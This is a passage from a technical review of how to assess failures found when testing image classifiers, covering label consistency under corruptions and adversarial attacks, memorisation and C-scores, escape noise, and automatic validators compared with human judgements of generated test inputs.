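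Blur was the most useful of the six changes on noisy images. A score from the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if it changes the label, the noise had probably produced the original label. Noise also made the networks more overconfident than any other type of corruption, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Across all 19 corruptions, adding consistency to confidence tended to help more when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

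However, a tester needs to know what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a model to detect errors from consistency and confidence together, then measured how much the consistency scores improved its AUROC on noisy images. The gain was 0.13 when the training images had the same kind of noise and 0.067 when they had only other kinds. It fell to 0.009 with clean training images and 0.002 with corruptions other than noise. On blurred images, adding consistency lowered AUROC by 0.046 when the detector was trained on the other types of corruption.

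### Attacked images

Attacks are designed to distort the logits. Kalita and Singh attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones, except in the last two columns, where images from other datasets replace the attacked ones. Feature displacement is how far the six changes move an image in the network's last internal layer. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from an image to the training classes in that layer, adjusted for how much the features vary.

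| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Combined score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Feature displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |

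Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would detect attacks better than softmax confidence, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. A consistency check has the advantage of catching images whose wrong label the model assigns confidently but changes easily. The combined score declined at larger budgets, probably because the attack moved images further past the decision boundary.

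The comparison with softmax confidence makes consistency look better than it should, though, because the attacks tended to raise confidence. An operator who knew this could instead flag the images with the highest confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.63, 0.90 and 0.98 at the three budgets. At the two larger budgets, this is better than the combined score and requires no altered copies. But it would fail against an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, and it would also flag the clearest clean images.

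An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but only by giving up most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

### Stable but wrong predictions

Consistency can also be high when predictions are wrong. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, a 2026 paper, warns that nearly all of an input's neighbours can share its label because a whole region has the same wrong label. Kalita and Singh found many such predictions on OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans with four classes. A frozen ResNet-18 labelled only 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but its average label stability was 0.913.

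One of the six changes, a 2° rotation, had no effect on these scans. They are only 28 pixels wide, so the rotation moves each pixel by less than half a pixel horizontally or vertically, and the software leaves the image unchanged. This raises the stability a little but can't explain most of the gap.

Class frequencies explain part of it. In the training data, 47.2% of the scans were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The classifier recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels.

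In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the class with mean 1 is a sixth as common as the other class in the training data. The best boundary then moves from 0 to ½ × log 6, or 0.90. On a test set with equal classes, the classifier now gets 46% of the class with mean 1 wrong, up from 16%. An input of 0 is still equally likely to belong to either class in the test set, but it is now well inside the region the classifier assigns to the other class. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its label consistency rises from 50% to 96%, although the input is no easier to classify.

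A tester who knows how often each class occurs in use can correct for these frequencies by adding log(share in use / share in training) to each logit. For OCTMNIST, this raises the drusen logit by 1.14 and lowers the normal logit by 0.64. Kalita and Singh applied the correction to 33 runs with different networks and training methods. The share of drusen scans that the classifiers recognised rose from 14% to 53%, and the average gap between accuracy and the combined score shrank by about 40%, from 0.264 to 0.162.

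The cause of the rest of the gap is unclear. Features learned from photographs might not suit retinal scans well, but a network trained only on the scans still had a gap of 0.206. Accuracy and consistency also measure different things, so they need not be equal even in a good classifier.

Kalita and Singh then produced the same effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The classifier recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, down from 77%, but their label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The 50-fold cut in examples barely affected the score, even though it made birds and cats much less typical in the sense of being well represented in the training set. This was not a strict test, though, because only the final layer was trained on the reduced set. The rest of the network had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds and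 cats.

### Evidence about typicality

The comparison with other datasets, in the last two columns of the table, is the experiment closest to a test of typicality. House numbers and CIFAR-100 images are atypical of CIFAR-10, so a good typicality score should rank them below CIFAR-10 test images. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.684 for house numbers and 0.725 for CIFAR-100, well below softmax confidence at 0.890 and 0.853. The combined score also had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on both datasets.

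The one exception, which was unexpected, was a combined score from the noisy copy alone. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.910, slightly above that of softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly below softmax confidence, at 0.846, and on images attacked with the largest budget it fell to 0.061. To benefit from this score, a tester would have had to decide in advance to use only the noisy copy for house numbers.

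Separating two datasets is also easier than ranking inputs within one. It doesn't show whether a score would place a truck in a rare pose below a truck in an ordinary one. Kalita and Singh aimed to detect errors, attacks and foreign images, and did not compare consistency with density or with how often inputs occur in use. Their results are strong evidence that label stability adds little to confidence on clean images, but only indirect evidence about typicality. A direct test would need inputs whose probabilities are known, such as those in FONTS and SineNet.

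Without such a test, a tester should not use label consistency to decide which failures are common. If the overturned school bus keeps its wrong label under blur, noise and slight rotation, the classifier will probably fail on similar views too. The tester still needs separate evidence of how often a car's camera would record such views.

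## What does retraining reveal about how well an input is represented?

When a classifier mislabels the overturned school bus, the cause may be an accident of one training run or a gap in the training set. A tester can tell which by training more classifiers on random parts of the same data and counting how many label the bus correctly. If models trained without an image still predict its label, the training set represents that image well. This measures how typical the image is of the training set, which can differ from how often similar inputs occur in use. Retraining ranks ordinary images sensibly, but substitutes that need less compute are unreliable for adversarial ones.

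### The memorisation and consistency scores

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, compare models that have trained on an image with models that have not. For a training set S and an image x with label y, the memorisation score is

mem(x, y) = P(a model trained on S labels x as y) − P(a model trained on S without x labels x as y)

The probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. A score near 0 means that the other images are enough to predict the label. A score near 1 means that models get the image right only if they have trained on it.

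Removing one image at a time would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. About 2,800 of the models trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not. If 99% of the models that trained on an image label it correctly and 20% of the others do, its score is the difference, 0.79.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, use only models that have not trained on the image, but they vary the amount of training data:

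C_n(x, y) = P(a model trained on n random examples other than x labels x as y)

The consistency score, or C-score, is the average of C_n over training sets that range from 10% to 90% of the data. If models trained on 10%, 50% and 90% of the data recognise an ordinary bus 90%, 98% and 100% of the time, the average is 0.96. If the figures for an odd bus are 5%, 20% and 50%, the average is 0.25. The C-score compares many models' labels for the same input with its true label, whereas label consistency compares one model's labels for altered copies of an input.

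Networks usually fit nearly all of their training images, so for a given subset size the memorisation score is close to 1 − C_n. The memorisation score and C_n are both regularity scores because they depend on how well models predict an example they weren't trained on.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, using features from a network trained on every image, only 38 images scored that high. Most of the memorisation evidently happens in the earlier layers. This makes it even harder to draw conclusions from Kalita and Singh's experiment with birds and cats, which reduced the training data for the last layer only.

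### What a low C-score can mean

Jiang and colleagues found that the images with the lowest C-scores included unusual examples, such as a burning "forest" and a fallen "bottle", but also ambiguous and mislabelled images. An ordinary photograph of a truck gets a low score if it is labelled a ship, however well models recognise trucks. On the house-number dataset SVHN, removing the lowest-scoring training images at first improved accuracy, but removing about 10,000 of them made it worse. Jiang and colleagues explain that the mislabelled images ranked lowest, followed by rare, correctly labelled images, which are useful for training. A tester who has checked an image's label can rule out a labelling mistake, but still can't tell from the score whether the image is rare or just ambiguous.

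A rare input can also have a high score. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the input 8 is extremely rare, but models trained without it would still almost always classify it correctly, so its C-score would be close to 1. The score measures whether the training set supports the right answer, which it can do without containing anything similar to the input.

Density and regularity were also nearly unrelated in real images. Jiang and colleagues computed a kernel density for each training image from pixel distances and compared it with the image's C-score. The rank correlation was −0.06 on CIFAR-10 and −0.10 on CIFAR-100. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, so a density based on a better measure might match the C-score more closely. The agreement improved when they used distances between a network's internal features and also accounted for the neighbours' labels.

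### Five scores on four datasets

Carlini and colleagues compared five scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each reflects a different idea of what it means for a dataset to represent an image well:

- Adversarial distance is the L2 length of the smallest change they could find that alters a model's label for the image. A longer distance counts as better representation.
- Holdout retraining takes a trained model and continues its training on a separate set of images. The score is the difference between the model's class probabilities for the image before and after, and a small difference counts as better representation.
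- Ensemble agreement measures how similar the class probabilities are across models of different sizes, trained on different subsets of the data.
- Model confidence is the average softmax confidence of a similar group of models.
- Private training uses differential privacy, a technique that limits the effect of any single example by shrinking its contribution to the model and adding noise. The score is the strongest privacy setting at which models still reliably label the image correctly.

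Continued training matters in the second method because random differences between training runs made the rankings unstable when Carlini and colleagues trained the comparison model from scratch.

The five rankings were strongly correlated overall. Ensemble agreement and model confidence had the highest correlation, which is unsurprising because they measure similar properties. On the three smaller datasets, adversarial distance also correlated very strongly with holdout retraining. Carlini and colleagues had not expected this, and they attribute it to both scores measuring how far an image is from the decision boundary, since an attack moves the image towards the boundary and retraining moves the boundary itself.

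For example, suppose inputs are single numbers and a classifier gives the label "bus" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so its boundary is at 0. The inputs 0.5 and 3 then have adversarial distances of 0.5 and 3. If retraining moves the boundary to 0.3, the probability of "bus" falls from 0.62 to 0.55 for the input 0.5, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 for the input 3. Adversarial distance and the change in probability after retraining therefore both rank 3 as better represented than 0.5.

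Both scores would rank 8 higher still, even with no training data near it. So if this explanation is right, the correlation shows that the two scores track the same boundary, and it adds little evidence that either measures how well an input is represented.

On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and model confidence instead. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet is harder. Models give most MNIST images, even mislabelled ones, a probability of at least 0.999, so confidence reveals little about distance to the boundary. Confidence varies more on ImageNet and can approximate that distance.

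### The human study

Carlini and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement by recruiting 400 people online, who assessed over 100,000 images from the three smaller datasets. Each person saw grids of nine random images from one class and picked either the most or the least representative image in each grid. Their choices correlated with all five scores.

The agreement was far from complete, though. When people picked the worst handwritten digit from nine random images, 25% of their choices were among the lowest 10% by adversarial distance. Random choices would give 10%, and choices that always matched the ranking would give about 61%, because that is how often a set of nine includes at least one image from the lowest 10%. Disagreement between people must explain some of the shortfall, since only 80% agreed on the worst image even when they saw identical grids.

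People choosing the worst aeroplane were told to pick any image that was not an aeroplane or, failing that, the one hardest to identify. By this standard, a sharp photograph of a very rare aircraft would not be the worst image. The study therefore supports the scores as measures of how recognisable an image is, but is weaker evidence that they measure how common it is.

### Where the scores disagreed

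The disagreements between scores were often more informative than the correlations. Carlini and colleagues looked for images in the top quarter by ensemble agreement and confidence but in the bottom half by the other three scores. They call these images memorised exceptions. Models are confident about these images only because they have memorised them. Examples include the Fashion-MNIST "shirt" that looks like a dress, shirts that look like shorts, and sneakers that look like boots.

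They also looked for images that ranked in the bottom quarter by private training but in the top half by the other scores, and called these uncommon submodes. On MNIST, these included every 1 with serifs in the training set. Ordinary models learn this small group of images well, while private training masks the contribution of any small group. Of the five scores, private training may therefore come closest to measuring how many similar images a dataset contains, but it can't distinguish a rare style from a mislabelled image without the other scores.

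Adversarial distance is a doubtful way to compare images from different classes. Models classify the digit 1 confidently, although it is easy to perturb. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a little extra ink can probably make it resemble another digit. A tester who ranked failures by adversarial distance would therefore treat ordinary 1s as poorly represented, even though models learn them easily.

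### Scoring a new test input

Some of these scores don't apply directly to a new input. The memorisation score compares models that have trained on the input with models that haven't, so it can be computed only for training data. Holdout retraining has the same restriction, so to score the test images, Carlini and colleagues trained models on the test set and then continued training them on the original training set.

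This workaround is risky for adversarial inputs, because the models learn from the altered images. *Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, cites work that found adversarial examples very atypical, and says that networks memorise most of them during adversarial training. If so, nearly every altered image would get a high memorisation score, and the score would not distinguish an altered photograph of an ordinary bus from one of an odd bus.

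The C-score is easier to extend to a new input, since no existing model has trained on it. A tester can train models on random subsets of the data and count how many give the input its true label, which someone has to supply. But for an image altered to fool one model, this count mostly measures whether the attack transfers to other models. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of an ordinary bus until one classifier labels it "boat". If 1,950 of 2,000 new models still label it "bus", the failure was mostly specific to the attacked model. If only 200 do, the attack exploits something that most models learn from this dataset. Neither result shows how many ordinary photographs of buses the dataset contains.

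The tester should also check whether the unaltered photograph was in the training data. Feldman and Zhang found that when one training image had a very large effect on how a model classified a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or from the same set of photographs. A model trained on the original may likewise recognise the altered version because the two are so similar.

The score is more useful for the overturned bus, because the search changed the object's pose instead of adding a pattern of pixels tailored to one model. If nearly all the new models fail too, the training set does little to help models recognise buses in that position. ImageNet may well have this gap. Jiang and colleagues describe most of its classes as a dense group of regular images with a tail of rare or ambiguous ones. The tail was smaller for school buses than for car wheels.

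Retraining can also identify which training images support a test input. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training image on a test image as

P(correct on the test image, if the training image was included) − P(correct on the test image, if it was not)

Suppose models label an overturned bus correctly 60% of the time if their training data included a particular photograph of a crash, and 20% of the time otherwise. The photograph's influence is the difference, 0.4. On CIFAR-100, 888 of the 10,000 test images had at least one memorised training image of the same class with an influence of 0.15 or more, and 774 of them had only one. Removing all the influential training images cut accuracy on those 888 test images from 72% to 45%.

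*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise concludes that models can hardly classify atypical test images correctly without memorising similar training images. So a correct label can depend on a single training example, and adding one or two photographs of overturned buses might fix the failure.

### APEX

Training many models is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need only one. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise inside a trained network. The input and the network's weights stay the same, but each layer's output a becomes

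a + σ × ξ

where ξ is a list of independent draws from a standard Gaussian and σ sets the strength of the noise. They run the same image through the network 1,000 times at each noise level, or 100 times for ImageNet, and record how often the network gives each label. The escape noise is the smallest σ at which the originally predicted label appears in at most half of the runs. If the label "horse" appears in 95% of runs at σ = 0.1, 70% at 0.2 and 45% at 0.3, the escape noise on this grid is 0.3.

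In one CIFAR-10 example, "horse" remained the dominant label for a typical horse image at σ = 0.2, while predictions for an atypical horse image shifted earlier towards labels such as "bird" and "airplane".

Ren and colleagues report strong correlations between escape noise and both regularity scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Images with high C-scores and low memorisation scores tended to keep their labels under stronger noise. They show this by plotting averages for groups of images, which can hide large differences within a group. Adding noise to the pixels produced a similar trend, so perturbing the internal layers may not be necessary for this purpose.

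Internal noise did have an advantage in another experiment, where Ren and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels. As the share rose, the average escape noise fell steadily for internal noise but showed no consistent pattern for noise in the pixels or the weights.

They also argue that escape noise is more than a measure of confidence. As training progressed, the average softmax confidence on 5,000 images rose while the average escape noise stayed about the same. This is good evidence that escape noise doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. However, two scores with different averages can still rank images in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show whether escape noise provides any information beyond confidence within one trained network.

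### From ordinary images to adversarial ones

A correlation between escape noise and the C-score on ordinary images doesn't justify using escape noise on adversarial ones, which Ren and colleagues did not test. The C-score measures how easily models predict the true label, while escape noise measures how stable one model's predicted label is. On ordinary images the predicted label is usually the true one, so the two scores can agree. When an attack makes the predicted label wrong, escape noise measures how stable the error is.

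Like label consistency, that stability depends on how far the attack moves the image past the decision boundary. Escape noise could therefore make one altered copy of a photograph look irregular and another look more regular than the original, even though the training set represents the original equally well in both cases.

A high correlation can also hide a complete failure on a small group of inputs. Suppose a score that takes little compute has a correlation of 0.90 with the C-score on ordinary images, and adversarial inputs then replace 1% of the images. If every adversarial input is 1.5 standard deviations above average on that score and 1.5 below on the C-score, the overall correlation falls only to about 0.86.

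Other substitutes raise similar doubts. Jiang and colleagues tested learning speed, measured as the average probability that a network gives to the correct label during training. Its rank correlation with the C-score reached about 0.9 on CIFAR-10. But measuring it requires training on the input, which creates problems for altered images. Carlini and colleagues had rejected a related score, the order in which a model learns its examples, because the order changed with the model's architecture.

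A relationship between averages may not hold for single images, even without an attack. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies how sharply the loss curves around an image. During training, the average curvature for training images rose along with the share of generated images that were memorised. But an individual image's curvature did not predict how many copies of it the model produced.

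Shortcuts can also go wrong in the choice of which images to score. *Anatomy of a failure*, another 2026 paper, estimates memorisation only for the hardest 5% of training images, and assumes that the rest are memorised very little or about equally across the domains it compares. The assumption of little memorisation would be wrong on CIFAR-100, where over a third of images had a memorisation score above 0.25.

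People can also manipulate memorisation scores deliberately. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers sellers of training data who want to raise these scores because buyers may pay more for high-scoring examples. The paper reports that altering images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 raised the scores, including those from substitutes that take less computation, such as loss curvature and learning speed. This is a reason to be wary of the scores on inputs that someone has chosen, although an altered image may deserve a high score because it really is unusual. For a tester, the greater danger is an unusual input that looks typical, which these attacks were not designed to produce.

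A tester could check a substitute by computing C-scores for a sample of adversarial inputs and comparing how the two measures rank only those inputs. For a handful of important failures, it is simpler to retrain than to use a substitute. If none of 20 models trained on random subsets labels the overturned bus correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of such models that would label it correctly has an upper limit of about 16%.

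## Do automatic scores agree with people about which inputs are valid?

A tester needs a test input's true label to score it by retraining, but an altered image may no longer fit its original label or may not show anything recognisable. People can judge this, but not for thousands of generated images, so researchers have built automatic validators. These agree with people about most images, mainly because people accept most images as valid. In a study by Riccio and Tonella, accepting every image would have matched people's judgements more often than either validator did.

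### Validity, naturalness and label preservation

Suppose a search alters a handwritten 9 until a classifier gives it a different label. If the search adds faint grey dots to the background, people can still confidently name the digit. The image is valid and its correct label is still 9, so the classifier has made a mistake, but the image isn't natural because handwriting doesn't produce grey dots. If the search instead opens the loop of the 9, the result may be a natural 4. That image is also valid, but its correct label has changed, so a classifier that labels it 4 is right. If the search bends the stroke into a squiggle that looks like natural pen marks but isn't any digit, the image is invalid and doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake.

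### How automatic validators work

The simplest validator measures the distance to known examples. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, use one in their tool DeepConcolic. Concolic testing alternates between running a program on actual inputs and solving equations for new inputs that would make it behave differently, for example by activating a neuron that no test has activated yet. DeepConcolic accepts a new input t′ as valid if

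‖t − t′‖ ≤ b for at least one labelled input t

where b is a limit that the tester chooses. The network then fails the test if it gives t′ a different label from the nearest labelled input.

This assumes that a change smaller than b preserves the label. When Sun and colleagues collected adversarial images, they allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, or changes to at most 100 pixels. Changing 100 of a digit's 784 pixels is probably enough to turn a 3 into an 8. The rule can also be too strict. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel value, it would reject almost any newly written digit, because the digit would differ from every training image by more than that in at least one pixel.

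Other validators use a variational autoencoder, which usually reconstructs images like its training data more accurately than unfamiliar ones. SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), rejects an image if its reconstruction error is above a threshold. The original version monitors a car's camera and smooths the error over time, so one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

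SelfOracle sets the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on the training images. The tester then chooses a false-alarm rate. For example, if the fitted curve has a shape of 4 and a scale of 0.01, the average error is 0.04. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.10, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at 0.16. The lower rate relies on the far tail of the curve, where the fit is hard to check because only about six of 60,000 training images would have errors that large.

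Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, set the threshold with a second dataset of anomalies. For handwritten digits they used pictures of clothing, and for house numbers they used CIFAR-10 photographs. Their autoencoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel value, and the score is the probability of the original image under these. They choose the threshold with the highest F-measure,

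F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of accepted images that are digits and recall is the share of digits that the validator accepts. Suppose one threshold accepts 98 of 100 digits and 20 of 100 clothing images, while a stricter one accepts 90 digits and 2 clothing images. The F-measures are 0.90 and 0.94, so the stricter threshold wins.

The validator reached an F-measure of 0.99 for handwritten digits and 0.94 for house numbers. But telling digits from clothing is much easier than telling a readable digit from an unreadable one. Dola and colleagues also chose these datasets partly to avoid a known problem with density models, which can score images from other datasets higher than the training data.

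The validator rejected an average of 42% of the images from three test generators. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic, even though DeepConcolic keeps only images that pass its own distance rule. So at least one of the two rules is a poor test of validity for these images, but nobody asked people to judge the images to find out which.

Dola and colleagues also added the validator's score to the objective of one of the generators, DeepXplore, which then produced 5.6 times as many valid images of handwritten digits. However, the same autoencoder guided the search and classified the results as valid or invalid, so this doesn't show that people would find more of the images valid.

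### Riccio and Tonella's comparison with people

Riccio and Tonella compared SelfOracle and Dola and colleagues' validator, which they call DAIV, with the judgements of 220 people. They used five test generators:

- DeepXplore changes the lighting or adds patches to an image.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- Sinvad changes the latent code of a generative model.
- Feature Perturbations changes values in the early layers of a generative model.
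- DeepJanus changes the control points of a digit stored as a line drawing.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, all meant to show a 5. Every generator except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images of pizza for an ImageNet classifier. Two people judged each image in an online survey, either picking the class it showed or saying that it didn't belong to the domain. Each survey included one trivially easy image to catch careless answers.

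In the table, "agreed" is the share of images on which the two people agreed about validity, and the next column is the share of those images that they judged valid. "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original class. The last two columns show how often each validator matched the two people's judgment on the images where they agreed with each other.

| Dataset | Generator | Agreed | Valid | Label kept | DAIV matched | SelfOracle matched |
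|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 11% | 16% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 40% | 100% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 91% | 99% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 46% | 75% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 96% | 96% |
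| SVHN | Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 80% | 81% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 39% | 38% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% | 60% | 60% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Riccio and Tonella describe the validators' average accuracy of 78% as a good match with human judgement. But a validator that accepted every image would have an accuracy of about 88%, averaged in the same way, because it would be right whenever people judged an image valid.

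In the counts behind the table, the validators were little help in finding invalid images. The two people agreed that 819 images were valid and 95 were invalid. DAIV rejected 42% of the invalid images but also 26% of the valid ones, while SelfOracle rejected 31% of the invalid images and 13% of the valid ones. Most of the correct rejections were house numbers from DeepJanus, which look like black-and-white outlines. The validators rejected nearly all of these, including 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle rejected none.

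On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid images and SelfOracle rejected 60, but both validators accepted all 18 invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella explain that the original digits have a completely black background, so even slight background noise makes an image unlike the training data. DeepXplore's lighting change also turned some digits into nearly blank images that nobody could recognise. These may well be the invalid images that the validators accepted, since an autoencoder can easily rebuild a blank image. This would resemble the tendency of density models to favour simple images.

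On ImageNet, both validators accepted every input. Riccio and Tonella think this happened because the training photographs are so varied that the autoencoders learn enough small features to rebuild almost any picture, even an incoherent patchwork. They suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what images mean.

### Why a validator cannot detect a changed label

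Most of the valid house numbers no longer showed their original digit. People judged 90% of Sinvad's inputs valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. So at most about six of its 100 reported failures were confirmed classifier mistakes.

Neither validator could have detected this, because each computes its score from the altered image alone, without the label of the image that the search started from. A clear 4 made from a 9 gets the same score as an identical 4 that someone wrote by hand. Even a perfect model of the data distribution would have this problem, since the probability of an image x is a sum over all the labels it could have:

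p(x) = p(x, label 0) + p(x, label 1) + … + p(x, label 9)

The probability of an image, p(x), is the sum of p(x, label) over all labels. When a typical 9 becomes a typical 4, the term for 9 falls and the term for 4 rises, so p(x) may not change. To detect the change, a validator would need the probability that the image is still a 9, which is p(x, label 9) / p(x). A model that estimates this is a classifier, and may make the same mistakes as the one under test.

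The search also makes lost labels more common. It alters an image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a good classifier should do so when a 9 becomes a 4. Riccio and Tonella also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid if the classifier was better. A high rate of lost labels may therefore partly reflect a good classifier rather than a bad generator.

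### Newer generative models

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* relied only on human judges, because automatic validators don't check whether an input keeps its intended label. The study compared variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model, using the same search for all three. For each model and task, the search started from up to 100 correctly classified images. It repeatedly mutated and combined their latent codes to reduce the classifier's confidence in the intended class relative to the strongest alternative. Two people judged each misclassified image, and 364 people took part across 182 surveys.

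The table gives results for the larger of two starting step sizes. Each cell shows the number of misclassified images, then how many of them both people judged valid, then how many of those kept their label.

| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
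| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

People judged 687 of the 1,104 apparent failures valid, and only 363 of those kept their label. Counting every misclassification as a failure would therefore give about three times as many failures as people confirmed. The share of valid images isn't directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because the totals here include images on which people disagreed.

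The diffusion model produced the most confirmed failures on photographs but the fewest on digits. It was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now old, so newer models may do better. The GAN and the diffusion model both received the intended class as part of their input, but their images did not reliably preserve it. For example, people saw a teddy bear in only 23 of the GAN's 71 valid images generated for the teddy-bear class. Starting with steps a tenth as large did not consistently improve validity or label preservation.

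### Perceptual distance as a substitute for naturalness

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured naturalness with LPIPS instead of asking people. LPIPS runs the original and altered images through a neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features for the two. A lower distance counts as more natural.

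The ranking of the four generators depended on the dataset. AdvGAN, which trains a GAN to produce small adversarial changes, had the lowest distance on MNIST (0.12). DeepHunter, which applies changes such as brightness shifts and rotations, had the highest distance on MNIST (0.45) but the lowest on CIFAR-10 (0.23) and ImageNet (0.22).

In Mzoughi and colleagues' study, Sinvad had a distance of 0.94 on ImageNet, where it produced invalid images such as plain black ones. The classifier got all of them wrong, which gave Sinvad a perfect score for revealing failures. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people judged 60% of Sinvad's ImageNet images valid, counting only the images they agreed on. That version used BigGAN, a much stronger generative model than Mzoughi and colleagues' variational autoencoder, which couldn't handle such detailed images. A tester therefore can't judge a search method separately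 from its generative model.

Mzoughi and colleagues report that generators that cause more errors tend to produce less natural images. This doesn't hold on MNIST, where AdvGAN had both the highest success rate (99.1%) and the lowest distance.

They call LPIPS a proxy and warn that other measures of naturalness might give contradictory results. A more basic problem is that LPIPS measures similarity to the original image rather than naturalness. An ordinary photograph of a different pizza would be natural but far from the original, while an exact copy of a malformed image would have a distance of zero. A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct.

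Mzoughi and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend beyond image classification. Text probably needs separate evidence, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while the sentence still sounds natural.

### When people disagree

Riccio and Tonella discard images when the two people judging them disagreed about validity, which matters most for the house numbers in SVHN. Of the 500 SVHN images, both people judged 296 valid and 70 invalid, and they disagreed about 134. The validity rate is 81% without the disputed images, 59% if they are all invalid, and 86% if they are all valid. For Sinvad's ImageNet images, people disagreed about 10 out of 20, so the validity rate, reported as 60%, could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

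Some of the agreement would also happen by chance. The assessors answered "valid" for the house numbers about 73% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 60% of images (0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.60). The actual agreement was 73%, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For handwritten digits, agreement was about 60% of the way from chance to perfect. House-number images are small and often blurry, which probably explains much of the difference.

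With only two judgements per image, a tester can't distinguish an ambiguous image from a careless answer. Suppose 80% of people would recognise a house number in an image. Two random people would both accept the image 64% of the time, both reject it 4% of the time and disagree 32% of the time, so the same image could end up in any of the three groups. More judgements per image would let the tester report the share of people who recognise the number instead of a yes or no.

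An input is valid only if a human expert can label it confidently, so an image that people disagree about should arguably count as invalid. That would favour the 59% figure for house numbers. Requiring an expert also limits who can judge, because online workers can recognise digits and pizzas, but a tester would need specialists for altered retinal scans.

Human judgement is the best available standard for validity and label preservation, because both depend on what people recognise. It is less reliable for typicality, which people largely disagreed about in Carlini and colleagues' study. People also judged at least 96% of DLFuzz's images valid on every dataset, but Riccio and Tonella note that the noise in these images would rarely occur in the real world unless a camera malfunctioned.

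## How should failures be weighted by how often their inputs occur?

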